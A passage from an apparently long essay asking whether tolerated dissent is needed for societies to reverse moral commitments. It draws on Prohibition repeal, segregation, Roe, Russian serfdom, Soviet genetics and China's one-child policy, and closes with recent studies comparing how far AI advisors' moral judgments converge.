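The obvious alternative explanation for repeal is the government's need for revenue. Before the income tax began in 1913, liquor taxes had supplied about a third of federal revenue, according to TribLive's *Prohibition Politics*. By 1920 the income tax supplied two-thirds, so the government could afford a ban until the Depression reduced people's incomes. Stayton's association used this argument, estimating that taxing liquor at 1918 rates in just seventeen states would raise over $900 million a year and that enforcement had cost a net $310 million since 1920.

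But voters had begun to turn against Prohibition before the crash of October 1929. In November 1928, 62.6 per cent of Massachusetts voters wanted Congress to start repeal, and the following April 63.3 per cent in Wisconsin voted to scrap the state's enforcement law. They could see that enforcement was failing. Congress was slower to change. In February 1929 it increased the penalties, and the ban's opponents had the support of less than a third of the Senate.

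So failed enforcement seems to have turned many voters against the ban, and the Depression gave politicians a pressing reason to act. The lobbies probably had their greatest influence on what the politicians chose to do. Many critics, including the main labour federation, wanted only to legalise beer, and in December 1927 a committee of prominent opponents recommended asking for little more than that. Du Pont's faction insisted on full repeal. Without that faction, the Depression might well have brought back beer and left the amendment in place. A small group of lawyers had also drafted the bills that states needed for their ratifying conventions, as Kyvig describes, and the whole process took about ten months in 1933. Historians credit Stayton's association with greatly speeding up repeal, according to the encyclopedia entry *Association against the Prohibition Amendment (AAPA)*. This fits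 better with the claim that tolerated dissent speeds up a reversal than with the claim that it makes one possible.

After Prohibition was repealed in 1933, its supporters became the tolerated minority. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union still exists, but it has never come close to bringing back the national ban.

### Why correcting mistakes is not enough

The objection to protecting dissent is that it protects whoever is in the minority, including people who want to undo commitments worth keeping. The campaigners for repeal are an example. Stayton opposed a constitutional amendment against child labour for much the same reason that he opposed prohibition, and James Wadsworth, the former senator who hosted the meetings that reorganised the association, had voted against women's suffrage.

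Defenders of toleration often answer that a society with free critics can at least correct its mistakes. It can also "correct" things that were not mistakes. Suppose that a society with the wrong view on some question has a chance *c* of dropping it in any year, and that a society with the right view has a chance *d* of dropping that. In the long run, it will hold the right view for this share of the time:

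*c* / (*c* + *d*)

If a society's chance of correcting an error (*c*) is 2 per cent and its chance of abandoning a correct view (*d*) is 1 per cent, it is right two-thirds of the time in the long run. If toleration doubles both chances, the society is still right two-thirds of the time but changes its mind twice as often. Errors then last half as long on average, which matters to anyone who fears lock-in. But correct views also last half as long, which is bad for people who live just after their society has got something right.

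Toleration makes the society right more often only if it raises *c* by a larger proportion than *d*, so its defenders have to show that it does. If it doubled *c* and raised *d* by 50 per cent, for example, the share would rise to about 73 per cent. Nobody can measure these chances for real moral questions.

### Segregation after 1954

In May 1954 the Supreme Court ruled in *Brown v. Board of Education* that states could not segregate public schools by race. White opponents founded the first Citizens' Council in Mississippi that July, and the councils had perhaps 250,000 members at their peak. Southern members of Congress, 101 in all, signed a manifesto against the ruling in 1956. Prince Edward County in Virginia closed its public schools for five years to avoid integrating them. Ten years after *Brown*, only about one Black child in a hundred in the former Confederate states went to school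 with white children.

Most of these segregationists were dissenters only in relation to the federal courts. At home they ran the government and used it to silence their critics, so their success doesn't clearly show that toleration helps bad causes. Alabama kept the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the main civil rights organisation, from operating in the state between 1956 and 1964. When 53 Black residents of Yazoo City, Mississippi, petitioned for integrated schools in 1955, the local council published their names in a newspaper. Employers and shopkeepers punished them, and nearly all withdrew. Restricting the segregationists' speech would have done little for those 53 people, because they needed protection from the power segregationists held over them.

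The better test came after federal laws of 1964 and 1965 took away much of that power. Segregationists could still publish, meet and run for office, and George Wallace, a former governor of Alabama, won five states in the 1968 presidential election. Yet they did not win the argument, and open support for segregated schools nearly disappeared. In 1942 about a third of white Americans told pollsters that Black and white children should go to the same schools, and by 1995, 96 per cent said so. Many schools remained segregated in practice because white families moved away or paid for private schools, so the segregationists kept more than the polls suggest.

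White Southerners had earlier reversed a commitment to racial equality. After the Civil War, the Constitution guaranteed Black men the vote. In 1872 Congress restored most former Confederates' right to hold office, and within about forty years the Southern states had taken the vote from most Black men. The men who did this relied heavily on murder and fraud, which the federal government gave up trying to stop. Tolerating this violence was probably a much bigger mistake than tolerating their speeches.

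### Forty-nine years against *Roe*

In January 1973 the Supreme Court ruled in *Roe v. Wade* that the Constitution protected a woman's right to an abortion. Opponents held their first annual march in Washington a year later. They wanted a constitutional amendment, but the one that the Senate voted on in 1983 got only 49 of the 67 votes it needed. In 1992 they lost again in the Supreme Court, even though Republican presidents had appointed eight of the nine justices. They kept lobbying over judicial appointments and writing state laws that a friendlier court might uphold. The court overruled *Roe* in June 2022, in a case about one of those laws.

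Opponents of abortion, like the campaigners against prohibition, had a demand ready when an opportunity came. But the campaigners against prohibition had persuaded most of the public, whereas about six in ten Americans still thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases. A minority that persists can win by persuading the people who choose judges.

Some people regard the 2022 decision as a moral correction comparable to abolition, and others as the loss of a basic right. The symmetry objection doesn't depend on which view is right, because supporters of legal abortion had been a tolerated minority too. In the 1960s they campaigned openly against laws that made abortion a crime in every state, and from 1967 a network of clergy in New York helped women find doctors willing to break those laws. Toleration helped to bring about *Roe* and later helped to overturn it, so whether *Roe* was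 right or wrong, toleration aided one good change and one bad one. Toleration still helps both sides. In August 2022 voters in Kansas, a conservative state, rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution.

### Who does the selecting?

Mill's argument from fallibility applies here, since white Mississippians in 1954 were as sure of their views as anyone today. It is a strong argument against letting a majority choose which critics may speak, but it doesn't show that protecting all critics improves a society's morals on balance. Someone who is confident, with good reason, that racial equality is right may see only risk in letting people campaign against it.

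The philosopher Karl Popper, an Austrian who wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) in exile from the Nazis, argued that a society which tolerates the intolerant without limit will lose its toleration. The Nazis had won 2.6 per cent of the German vote in 1928 and 37 per cent in July 1932, and they used the republic's freedoms until they could abolish them. Popper still thought it most unwise to suppress intolerant philosophies as long as argument and public opinion could keep them in check, though people often quote him in support of banning hateful opinions. He claimed a right to suppress these philosophies, by force if necessary, when their followers refuse to argue and answer with fists or pistols.

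Popper's limit on tolerance, which applies to people who answer arguments with violence, would permit Prohibition campaigners, marchers against *Roe* and a segregationist newspaper. It would have stopped the gangs that drove Black voters from the polls in the 1870s. It is the most useful of the replies because it protects the means of reversing a bad decision later. But it doesn't distinguish good aims from bad ones. Haiti's rebels also used weapons, though nobody had offered them an argument.

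Governments can also abuse Popper's exception by exaggerating the danger. In 1951 the Supreme Court upheld the prison sentences of leaders of the small American Communist Party for conspiring to advocate overthrowing the government. Harry Hay had learned to organise in that party.

Herbert Marcuse, a left-wing German-American philosopher, argued in "Repressive Tolerance" (1965) that equal toleration in an unequal society mostly helps those who already have power. In his view, they own the newspapers and can let critics talk because talk changes so little. He therefore proposed to tolerate left-wing movements and withdraw toleration from right-wing ones, including groups that promoted racial discrimination or opposed the extension of public services.

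He was right that equal freedom doesn't give dissenters equal influence. A rich minority can wait much longer for its opportunity than a poor one. Seven men supplied almost 29 per cent of the repeal association's income between 1928 and 1932, according to Kyvig, while *ONE* had to survive on subscriptions and its editors' own money.

Marcuse's remedy requires someone to choose which dissent to tolerate. He thought the right judges were people who had learned to think rationally and independently, but he had no way to put them in charge. In the United States of 1965, the job would probably have gone to the FBI, which had a secret programme to disrupt the Ku Klux Klan but was also tapping Martin Luther King's telephone.

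A rule that doesn't let officials choose which causes to protect can help people whom its first beneficiary hated. In 1969 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Klan leader in Ohio, holding that a state may punish advocacy of violence only if it is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. In 1982 the court applied the same test to protect an NAACP official, Charles Evers, who had made threatening speeches during a boycott of white merchants in Mississippi.

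### Does open criticism favour the better cause?

Toleration may help good causes more than bad ones, partly because many bad commitments depend on people not seeing the harm they do. In 1955 white men in Mississippi murdered Emmett Till, a Black boy of fourteen, and his mother insisted on an open coffin so that people could see his body. Photographs of it in the Black press brought many people into the civil rights movement. In 1963 television showed police in Birmingham, Alabama, using dogs and fire hoses on marchers, many of them children. Segregationists were free to broadcast too, but they had nothing comparable to show. Defenders of slavery burned abolitionist mail, and the Nazis burned Hirschfeld's library, presumably because they expected their causes to suffer if people kept reading.

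This argument has some force, but almost every movement can point to suffering. Prohibitionists talked about men who drank their wages and beat their wives, and such men existed. Drinking did fall under Prohibition, according to recent research that Dighe cites. Opponents of abortion show photographs of fetuses and call them the hidden victims, while defenders of abortion point to women who died after illegal operations. Free discussion brings both kinds of evidence into the open without settling how much a fetus matters. A movement can also invent its victims, as the Nazis did when they claimed that a Jewish conspiracy was preying on Germans.

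Using past reversals as evidence also risks circularity, because those reversals shaped the values by which people now judge them. A list of such reversals will seem to show that free criticism favours good causes, whether or not it does.

Open criticism probably favors better causes most clearly when a commitment rests on a factual claim that experience can refute. Du Pont changed his mind because he could compare the commissioner's account of prohibition with that of his managers, who had no reason to fear telling him the truth. Sabin and the temperance women both said they wanted to protect children from drink, so reports of teenagers in illegal bars counted as evidence to both. The two sides of the abortion debate disagree about what would count as a failure, and another forty-nine years of free speech may not change that.

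## Have commitments been reversed where critics were suppressed?

Haiti's rebels freed themselves while armies were trying to put them down, so the strict claim has at least one exception. But successful slave revolts were so rare that the claim could still hold for nearly every other reversal. Testing it requires looking beyond the movements that had some freedom and won. The cases fall into four groups.

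| | Commitment reversed | Commitment kept |
|---|---|---|
| Critics tolerated | British slavery; American Prohibition | American ban on hard drugs; eating animals |
| Critics suppressed | Haitian slavery; Saudi slavery; Russian serfdom (with some doubt) | Slavery in the Deep South until the Civil War |

If commitments could be reversed only where critics were tolerated, the bottom left box of the table, which holds reversals under suppression, would be empty. The top right box holds cases where critics were tolerated but no reversal followed. Those cases can't refute the strict claim, because toleration could be necessary without being sufficient, but they are relevant to the weaker claim that toleration makes reversals more likely. Soviet genetics and China's one-child policy are hard to place in the table because both governments silenced most critics and protected a few.

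### The tsar and the serfs

Russian landlords could buy and sell their serfs, and for a long time it was dangerous to criticize this in print. In 1790 Alexander Radishchev, a customs official, published a book about the serfs' misery, and Catherine the Great sent him to Siberia. In 1849 the police of Nicholas I arrested a discussion circle whose members wanted to end serfdom. Several of them, including Dostoevsky, faced a firing squad before learning of their reprieve. *The Government and the Great Reforms of the 1860s* calls the years from 1848 to 1855 a "terror of censorship".

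Alexander II abolished serfdom in 1861. His reforms freed roughly 40 per cent of the population, according to *Great Reforms (Russia)*. Russia had just lost the Crimean War, and History Today's *The Emancipation of the Russian Serfs, 1861* argues that serfdom had failed to supply the soldiers the country needed. In 1856 the tsar told his nobles that it was better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for the serfs to do it from below.

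Russia had also become freer by then. After Nicholas died in 1855, people passed around handwritten plans for reform, and the writer Mikhail Saltykov-Shchedrin, back from exile, was astonished at how openly everybody talked. This looks like the late break in persecution that Mill thought an opinion needed. But the press could discuss serfdom at length only from about 1858, after the government had committed itself to reform, so printed criticism had more influence on the terms of emancipation than on the decision to attempt it.

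The critics who mattered most were probably inside the government. Even Nicholas set up several commissions on the peasant problem, as EBSCO notes, so some officials were allowed to discuss in private what Radishchev had been exiled to Siberia for publishing. According to Dolbilov, most historians of the reform now credit it to an "enlightened" bureaucracy. Konstantin Kavelin, a historian who mentored these officials, circulated an emancipation plan in manuscript. When a journal printed part of it in 1858, he lost his post as tutor to the tsar's heir.

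The abolition of serfdom therefore shows that a reversal doesn't require years of public criticism beforehand. It may still require that some people be free to disagree, as the officials were.

### Slavery in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia is a clearer exception. In 1962 it had no elected parliament, no legal parties and no abolition society. On 6 November, Crown Prince Faisal issued a ten-point reform programme that included the abolition of slavery. Knauerhase (1975), in *Saudi Arabia a Brief History*, treats the programme as an expression of the kingdom's religious mission.

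Most of the pressure came from abroad. According to *Slavery in Saudi Arabia*, after the United Nations condemned slavery in 1948, the British Anti-Slavery Society said that the Arabian Peninsula had about a million slaves and demanded a UN committee on the subject. The figure was a campaigner's estimate. President Kennedy wanted a stronger UN, which gave the society's campaign more weight. Faisal also needed American support that autumn because officers allied with Egypt had just overthrown the monarchy in neighbouring Yemen.

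A Saudi opinion piece in Arab News presents the abolition of slavery as the state's own achievement, thirty years after the kingdom's founding and without a civil war. Saudi Arabia does compare well with the United States in avoiding a civil war. But foreign pressure explains why the government acted in 1962, and the piece offers no explanation of its own.

So a country can reverse a moral commitment without tolerating critics of its own. But the society that pressed for the change worked legally in London and had grown out of the British campaigns of the previous century. As with the gay Germans who read a magazine from Zurich, one country's toleration helped people in another. The weaker claim that every reversal needs tolerated critics somewhere in the world may be true of the last two centuries, but it is almost impossible to test, because there has always been some fairly tolerant country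 whose influence a historian could point to.

### Geneticists and physicists

Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet agronomist, denied that genes existed and claimed that plants pass on traits they acquire from their surroundings. The Communist Party enforced this scientific doctrine as if it were a moral commitment, and Lysenko's side claimed that genetics served racism and eugenics. The case shows how critics can survive in a country that tries to remove them.

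By the early 1940s, the Soviet police had arrested many leading geneticists. Several were shot, and the most famous, Nikolai Vavilov, died in prison. Krementsov (1996) writes that others kept posts in universities and a few laboratories. In August 1948, Lysenko addressed a meeting of the agricultural academy, and Stalin had helped to plan the meeting. Only 8 of the 56 speakers defended genetics, according to *Lysenkoism Against Genetics*. At the end, Lysenko revealed that the party's Central Committee had approved his report. Three of the eight recanted at once, and all the others except Joseph Rapoport followed. Rapoport lost his party membership and could not return to science for about ten years. That autumn, 127 university teachers lost their jobs, and officials destroyed textbooks and laboratory strains.

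Some plant breeders kept using genetics while pretending to follow Lysenko. This saved their wheat, but it also made his methods look better than they were.

Soviet physicists were safer, although Party philosophers had attacked relativity and quantum mechanics as "idealistic" for decades. Officials had planned a session to condemn modern physics too, but they cancelled it because the country needed the bomb. *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism* (1999) connects the physicists' resistance to these attacks with the history of Soviet nuclear weapons.

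In 1955 three biologists wrote a letter asking the party leadership to end Lysenko's control of biology. More than 300 scientists signed it, including the physicist Lev Landau and leading figures in the nuclear and space programmes, and Lysenko soon lost the presidency of the academy. The genetics laboratories in physics institutes date from 1956 and 1957, after the letter, though some accounts suggest that geneticists had been sheltering there all along. Ichikawa's *Against the Lysenkoites' Hegemony* describes another refuge, a genetics institute that opened in Siberia in 1957 while Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, still supported Lysenko. The state's interest in the effects of radiation helped to justify the institute. Lysenko lost his protection for good only when Khrushchev fell in 1964.

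The letter is consistent with the claim about toleration, because repression had eased after Stalin's death in 1953. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* says that this made the letter possible. The state tolerated some dissent from physicists because they were useful, and their support gave the biologists some protection. Moral critics can rarely get protection this way. A government that needs physicists to build a bomb has a reason to tolerate their dissent, but it has no comparable need for people who think its prisons are cruel. Geneticists could also rely on foreign laboratories to continue work in their field, and crop failures gave them evidence that party officials could easily understand.

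### The county that could have two children

China began to limit most couples to one child in 1980. The missile scientist Song Jian and an economist had warned the leaders who adopted the rule that the population was on course to reach 4.26 billion by 2080, according to Jamaica Gleaner (2026). At a 1979 conference, Liang Zhongtang, who taught at a Communist Party school in Shanxi province, had argued for two children per couple. He recalled in Sixth Tone's *Pioneer of Two-Child Policy Ignored for Three Decades* that nobody there supported or opposed him.

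Liang got another chance because villagers were defying the rule. They hid pregnancies, bribed officials and sometimes attacked them, and a brutal sterilisation campaign in 1983 made matters worse. The following year the party decided to "open a small hole to close a large hole", meaning it would allow some second births to prevent many illegal ones. According to Riley's *The Experiment of Eight Million People* (2017), Liang then sent the leadership a report arguing that China could meet its population target even if rural couples had two children, provided they waited between births. Two sympathetic experts, one of them the health minister's son, took up his idea, and the premier and the party's general secretary both wrote approving comments. In July 1985, after another letter from Liang, the county of Yicheng began a trial in which a woman who had her first child after 24 could have a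 second after 30.

Officials imposed an unwritten condition that nobody publicise the trial, because they feared other counties would want the same. Liang could therefore keep a working alternative going, but most people who would have welcomed it never heard of it. In 1988 the government considered extending the two-child rule across the countryside. Instead it let rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl, and cut the number of two-child trials from 45 to 13.

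Yicheng's population grew by 20.7 per cent between 1982 and 2000, against 25.5 per cent for the whole country, which suggests that the stricter rule had been unnecessary. A group of demographers studied Yicheng and three other trial areas and asked the government to change the policy in 2004, in 2009 and again in January 2015. The last request had 40 signatures. Peng Peiyun, a retired minister who had once run the policy herself, made sure that it reached President Xi Jinping. That October the party announced that all couples could have two children. (Obituaries later praised Peng as a reformer, which the commentary in the Jamaica Gleaner disputes on the ground that she had perpetuated an inhumane policy.)

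The demographers may have had less influence than this sequence suggests. China had partly relaxed the rule in 2013, and by the time of the 2015 decision only 1.69 million of the 11 million newly eligible couples had applied for a second child. An official who led an internal review told Riley that her team had looked mainly at the low number of applications and less at places like Yicheng. Liang himself is discouraged: "If you're not a policymaker, it's hard to make a difference." But investigators from the state news agency did examine the trial counties.

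Liang compared himself to a reformist critic within the church, like Martin Luther, according to Marketplace (2010), although Luther had to leave the church. The party tolerated people who proposed a different number of children, but not those who attacked the coercion. Chen Guangcheng, a blind activist who publicised forced abortions and sterilisations in Shandong province in 2005, spent more than four years in prison and eventually fled to the United States. In 2015 the government changed the birth limit but kept its power to set one, although Liang wanted it to give up birth limits altogether.

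Critics whom a ruler protects can change a policy in a closed system, but he will usually protect only those who accept his right to rule. Tolerating only promising dissenters always carries this risk of biased selection, and the risk is greater when the person who decides which dissenters are promising is the one they criticise.

### Free to speak and still losing

Opponents of the American war on drugs have campaigned legally for more than fifty years. The main group for legalising marijuana was founded in 1970, and in 1972 a commission appointed under President Nixon recommended ending prosecution for possessing small amounts, which Nixon ignored. About half the states have since legalised marijuana for adults, but selling heroin or cocaine is still a crime everywhere in the country. In 2020 Oregon's voters removed criminal penalties for possessing small amounts of any drug. The state's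 legislature restored them in 2024, after public drug use and overdose deaths had turned many people against the change.

People who object to eating animals have waited longer. English vegetarians founded a national society in 1847, and their successors have rarely faced legal trouble. They have well-developed arguments, support from famous philosophers and many cookbooks. In 2023, 4 per cent of Americans told Gallup that they were vegetarian, a slightly smaller share than in 1999. The world now produces roughly five times as much meat as it did in the early 1960s.

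These campaigns confirm that toleration is not enough. Most people seem to resist both because they like things as they are or fear the alternative, and free speech doesn't remove either reason. The campaigns might still be early versions of successful ones. In 1750, Quaker antislavery would have looked like a few eccentrics who had talked for sixty years and achieved almost nothing. But if believers in toleration count every failure as a success that hasn't happened yet, no amount of failure can count against their theory.

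### Why the famous cases mislead

People interested in moral change usually begin with movements that succeeded, which can make toleration look more important than it is. Suppose that 900 movements operate legally and 100 under persecution, and that a tenth of each succeed. A historian who studies only the 100 successes will find that 90 were legal. She may conclude that toleration is almost indispensable, although in this example it makes no difference to whether a movement succeeds.

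Missing records can also mislead her in the opposite direction. Suppose persecution works, so that only 5 of the 100 persecuted movements succeed, and 80 of the 95 failures leave no trace. She will find records of 20 persecuted movements, 5 of which succeeded, so persecuted movements will seem to succeed a quarter of the time, more often than legal ones. This error may partly explain Johnson's belief that truth always survives persecution, since he was unlikely to have heard of truths that did not survive.

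Persecutors also target people who record what happened. The biologist Zhores Medvedev wrote a history of Lysenko's rise and fall that circulated in secret copies. After it appeared in English, the Soviet authorities confined him in a psychiatric hospital and later stopped him from returning from a visit to London, according to *Human genetics in troubled times and places*. The story survived because Medvedev lived through the persecution and a foreign publisher could print his book.

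Nobody knows how large either error is, so counting known cases can't show how much toleration raises the chance of a reversal. Comparing similar places gives better evidence, but good pairs are scarce, and even the Quakers of Pennsylvania and Barbados are an imperfect match.

### Would someone else have done it?

In *Moral Teleology* (2023), the philosopher Hanno Sauer argues that social change is biased towards moral improvement, a theory on which particular critics matter much less. He thinks certain mechanisms push societies in a better direction fairly reliably, though he doesn't think history has a fixed destination or that progress is guaranteed. Growing societies, for example, have to cooperate with more kinds of people and tend to admit them on fairer terms. Scientific discoveries discredit prejudices about group differences. Some people try new ways of living and show that an old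 rule was unnecessary. Social movements are one mechanism among several. Institutions then store the gains and pass them on, so progress happens mainly in institutions rather than in individual minds.

If this is right, dissenters are largely replaceable. If Benjamin Lay had stayed in England, the same pressures would sooner or later have produced another dissenter like him, or would have worked without one. Saudi Arabia's abolition of slavery fits the theory quite well. Other countries had settled the moral argument long before, and by 1962 a treaty and a UN declaration had recorded their conclusion, so Faisal could adopt it without anybody repeating the argument in Riyadh. The end of the one-child rule fits too, since an ageing population and a shrinking workforce would have put pressure on any government.

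Sauer's slogan, a Latin phrase he takes from Emerson, says that things refuse to be mismanaged for long. But "for long" can mean a very long time. Slavery lasted for thousands of years, and the one-child rule stayed in force for decades after there was evidence against it. Christopher Leslie Brown's view that organised opposition to slavery was very unlikely also counts against the idea that someone else like Lay was bound to appear. The theory may describe the direction of change over centuries but be of little use to people waiting for that change.

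It also doesn't make dissent unnecessary. People still have to conduct the experiments in living and take part in the movements, and a thorough enough government could prevent both. Sauer says the mechanisms will work if people stop sabotaging them, and suppressing critics is presumably a form of sabotage. On his view, a society needs some dissenters, though no particular one is essential.

### A more exact precondition

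The philosopher J. L. Mackie described a kind of cause that fits this evidence better than a strict precondition does. His example in "Causes and Conditions" (1965) is a short circuit that starts a house fire. The short circuit was not necessary, because an overturned stove could have started a fire, and it was not sufficient, because there also had to be flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. The three together were enough to cause the fire, but the other two would not have been enough without the short circuit. Mackie called such a cause an *INUS condition*, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition for the result.

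Tolerated dissent seems to be a condition of this kind. In simplified form, the histories of slavery suggest that a country abolishes it if

(*T* and *N* and *P*) or (*M* and *W*) or (*F* and *R*)

The first combination roughly describes Britain. *T* stands for tolerated critics, *N* for a public that mostly owns no slaves, and *P* for a parliament that sometimes changes hands. In the combination for Haiti, *M* stands for an enslaved majority and *W* for a colonial power at war. In the one for Saudi Arabia, *F* stands for foreign pressure and *R* for a ruler who can change the law by himself. Each combination leaves out a great deal, and none is sufficient as it stands.

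Britain had both *N* and *P* for most of the eighteenth century but did nothing about slavery until the critics organised. This suggests that *N* and *P* would not have been enough without *T*.

Being an INUS condition does not make a factor especially important, since the ink on the petitions was probably one too. Ink is easy to replace, so it is more useful to ask what could have replaced the critics. In Russia and China, people whom the government employed or protected took their place. They could persuade a ruler because he had only to change his own mind, but they could not have collected a million signatures.

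Tolerated critics have therefore been very hard to replace in only one route to reversal, where reformers must persuade a public or a legislature that could safely refuse. Where one ruler can decide, a few protected advisers or a foreign government may take the critics' place, although the advisers can seldom question the ruler's own power. Where the victims are numerous enough to win by force, they don't need to be tolerated, but they may have to fight a war.

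## Do AI advisors all give the same moral advice?

Reformers who had to persuade a public needed someone to give unpopular answers to moral questions. People now put many such questions to *AI advisors*, general AI systems like ChatGPT that they consult about what to think or do. A large country has many kinds of human advisors, including cranks and a few dissenters like Benjamin Lay, but a handful of companies supply most AI advisors. *Convergence* means that different AI systems give the same moral judgments or rank values in the same order. Convergence would matter little if users ignored the advice, but whether they do is a separate question.

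### Ten models and 47 people

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models, five from American companies and five from Chinese ones. The researchers collected 3,000 posts from Reddit, a discussion site where people ask strangers for advice about work, money, education, relationships and ethics. For each post, two of the models, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5, each wrote ten possible responses, one for each basic human value in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, tradition, power, benevolence and self-direction. The researchers arranged these responses into 15,000 multiple-choice questions, each with four options representing different values.

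In one question, a separated parent complains that the other parent, without discussing it first, is taking their three-year-old son to a new partner's house, where there will be a bouncy castle. The options are to demand a say in all such plans, propose a meeting about what the parents had agreed, focus on how much the boy will enjoy the bouncy castle, or remind the other parent of the family's traditions.

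Each model had a profile of ten numbers showing how often it chose each value. The correlation between two profiles is 1 if they follow the same pattern, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposites. Every pair of models had a correlation between 0.99 and 1.00, and the models' countries of origin made almost no difference. Correlations between people who answered a sample of the same questions ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

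This contrast arises partly because the study collected far more data from most models than from each person. Huang and colleagues recruited 55 people born and living in the United States and kept the 47 who passed the attention checks. Each of them answered about 107 questions. Nine of the ten models answered all 15,000 questions, in five different wordings, and the other model answered 10% of them. A given value was therefore an option about 43 times for a person and 6,000 times for most models. If a person or model would choose that value a quarter of the time it appears, chance alone would typically shift a person's score by 6 or 7 percentage points and a model's by about half a point.

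Noise like this pulls correlations towards zero. If it were about as large as the real differences between values, two people with identical priorities would have a measured correlation of only about 0.5 on average. The participants were also careless or undecided at times, since they gave the same answer to a repeated question only 69 per cent of the time. Noise alone would rarely push a correlation as low as −0.79, so some participants probably had very different priorities. But 47 Americans are too few to show how varied people are in general.

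A profile also doesn't show the individual verdicts. Suppose two people with miserable jobs ask for advice. One advisor tells the first person to quit for the sake of freedom and the second to stay for the sake of security, and another advisor tells them the reverse. The advisors disagree about both people, yet their profiles are identical. So a correlation of 1.00 doesn't mean that the models gave the same advice to anyone. They probably often did, though partly because some options are better advice than others. For example, proposing a meeting seems the sensible answer to the bouncy-castle question whatever one's values are.

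The most important number in the study may be the 0.99 correlation between the average profile of the models and the average profile of the people. All ten models had roughly the priorities of the average participant, but they lacked the spread of opinion around that average. A society needs that spread to find its mistakes, because the average Pennsylvanian of 1738 was not going to start a movement against slavery.

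The models could identify minority answers but seldom chose them unless asked to. When Huang and colleagues asked four of them to pick the option that best matched a particular value, such as tradition or power, the models chose correctly 88.7 per cent of the time.

Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, used a different set of 5,728 Reddit dilemmas, each with two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town. GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Gemini all tended to prefer exploration and growth to benevolence and connection. This seems to conflict with the results of a questionnaire that Huang and colleagues also gave their models, on which the models put benevolence near the top. The conflict may come more from how the values were labeled than from differences between the models, since Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o decide which value each option stood for.

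### Easy cases and disputed ones

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) compared the verdicts of five models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba, on 100 moral scenarios. Each model judged the scenarios twice, once answering immediately and once using its reasoning mode to work through the problem first. Madur measured agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is 1 when all the judges agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Alpha was 0.78 without reasoning and 0.79 with it.

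All five models gave the same immediate verdict on 79 of the scenarios. On the other 21, their agreement was close to chance (alpha = 0.08). This contrast is partly a result of Madur sorting the scenarios by whether the models agreed. But philosophers also dispute most of the 21, such as torturing a terrorist to find a bomb, editing the genes of embryos, or pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five others. Reasoning raised alpha on the 21 disputed scenarios to 0.23, though with so few scenarios the increase could be due to chance. Reasoning also led a single model to dissent in each of four scenarios where the models had been unanimous.

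Madur did not compare the models with human participants. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people judged 100 everyday dilemmas, and their agreement on what to do was between 0.32 and 0.36 on a similar scale. This suggests that people agree less than models do, but the dilemmas were different. Many of Madur's scenarios are also textbook examples, and the models may have learned the textbook answers.

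The models' agreement on the 79 easy cases is a worry if the aim is to find society's hidden mistakes. Their disagreement about hard cases such as torture and gene editing is less help, because everybody already knows those are controversial. The commitments that later generations find appalling are often ones that hardly anybody questioned at the time. An Englishman of 1700, for example, would probably have put the lawfulness of slavery among the easy cases. Most of the 79 unanimous verdicts are presumably right, but the models' agreement doesn't help identify the wrong ones.

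Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared models' moral verdicts with people's on 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. Other users had given 51,776 verdicts, an average of 32 per dilemma. The researchers asked each model about a dilemma as many times as people had judged it, then compared the shares of human and model verdicts that called the behaviour acceptable. The models came close to the human share when nearly all the people agreed. When people were almost evenly divided, the best models missed it by about 34 percentage points, because they often settled on one answer, usually "acceptable".

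Comparing one model with a crowd is a little unfair, since nobody expects one person to give 32 different verdicts on the same quarrel. The people had also read the original posts, while the models read versions that another model had rewritten. But millions of people can consult the same model, far more than would consult any one friend, so if they ask about a question on which the public is evenly split, most of them may hear the same side.

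### The same verdict for different reasons

An advisor's reasons matter as well as its verdicts, because reversing a moral commitment usually takes an argument that people can pass on. Thomas Clarkson took much of his argument from a book by Anthony Benezet. Two advisors that both condemn a practice could still give different arguments against it, and one of those arguments might also apply to something that nobody condemns yet.

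In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) asked people and models for verdicts and reasons on 500 short cases. Three of the five human participants judged each case. The three leading models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, matched the human majority verdict about 88 or 89 per cent of the time. The models agreed with one another on 91 per cent of verdicts, and the people agreed with one another on 88 per cent. This difference is much smaller than the one Huang and colleagues found. But all five participants had a broadly Central European background, so a more varied group might have disagreed more.

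The difference was clearer in the reasons. When judges called an everyday action wrong, they could tick one or more of ten principles, including harm, honesty, justice and keeping promises. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two judges by dividing the number of principles both ticked by the number either ticked. The overlap averaged 0.42 between people, 0.69 between the leading models, and 0.35 between people and models. The models' reasons were therefore much more like one another's than like those of the people whose verdicts they matched.

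In one case, a driver says he doesn't have to pay a toll because he stole the car. Every judge rejected this excuse. Two of the three people called it irrelevant to whether he owed the toll, while all the models called it morally wrong. The theft was wrong, but that doesn't explain why he should pay. In cases about duties, the principle people used most often was promise-keeping. The models used it far less and talked more about harm, respect and justice.

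Russo and colleagues found a similar narrowness on Reddit. The ten values that models mentioned most made up 81.6 per cent of all the values in their explanations, against 35.2 per cent for people's ten commonest. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3 per cent of the models' mentions and 5.5 per cent of people's. (Another AI system picked out the values, so these figures depend on how well it did so.)

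Machidon and colleagues point out that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its verdict. This hardly matters to a user, because the stated reasons are the ones he can repeat to somebody else. If his friends consult other models, they will probably get much the same reasons.

### Where the advisors disagree

Some studies find far less convergence. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) reports that a 2025 study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva found low agreement between models on everyday dilemmas. Each model was consistent with itself, but the models took different moral stances. Van Nuenen links the differences to how companies train their models. If this is right, someone asking about an ordinary family quarrel can get a different verdict by switching to another company's product.

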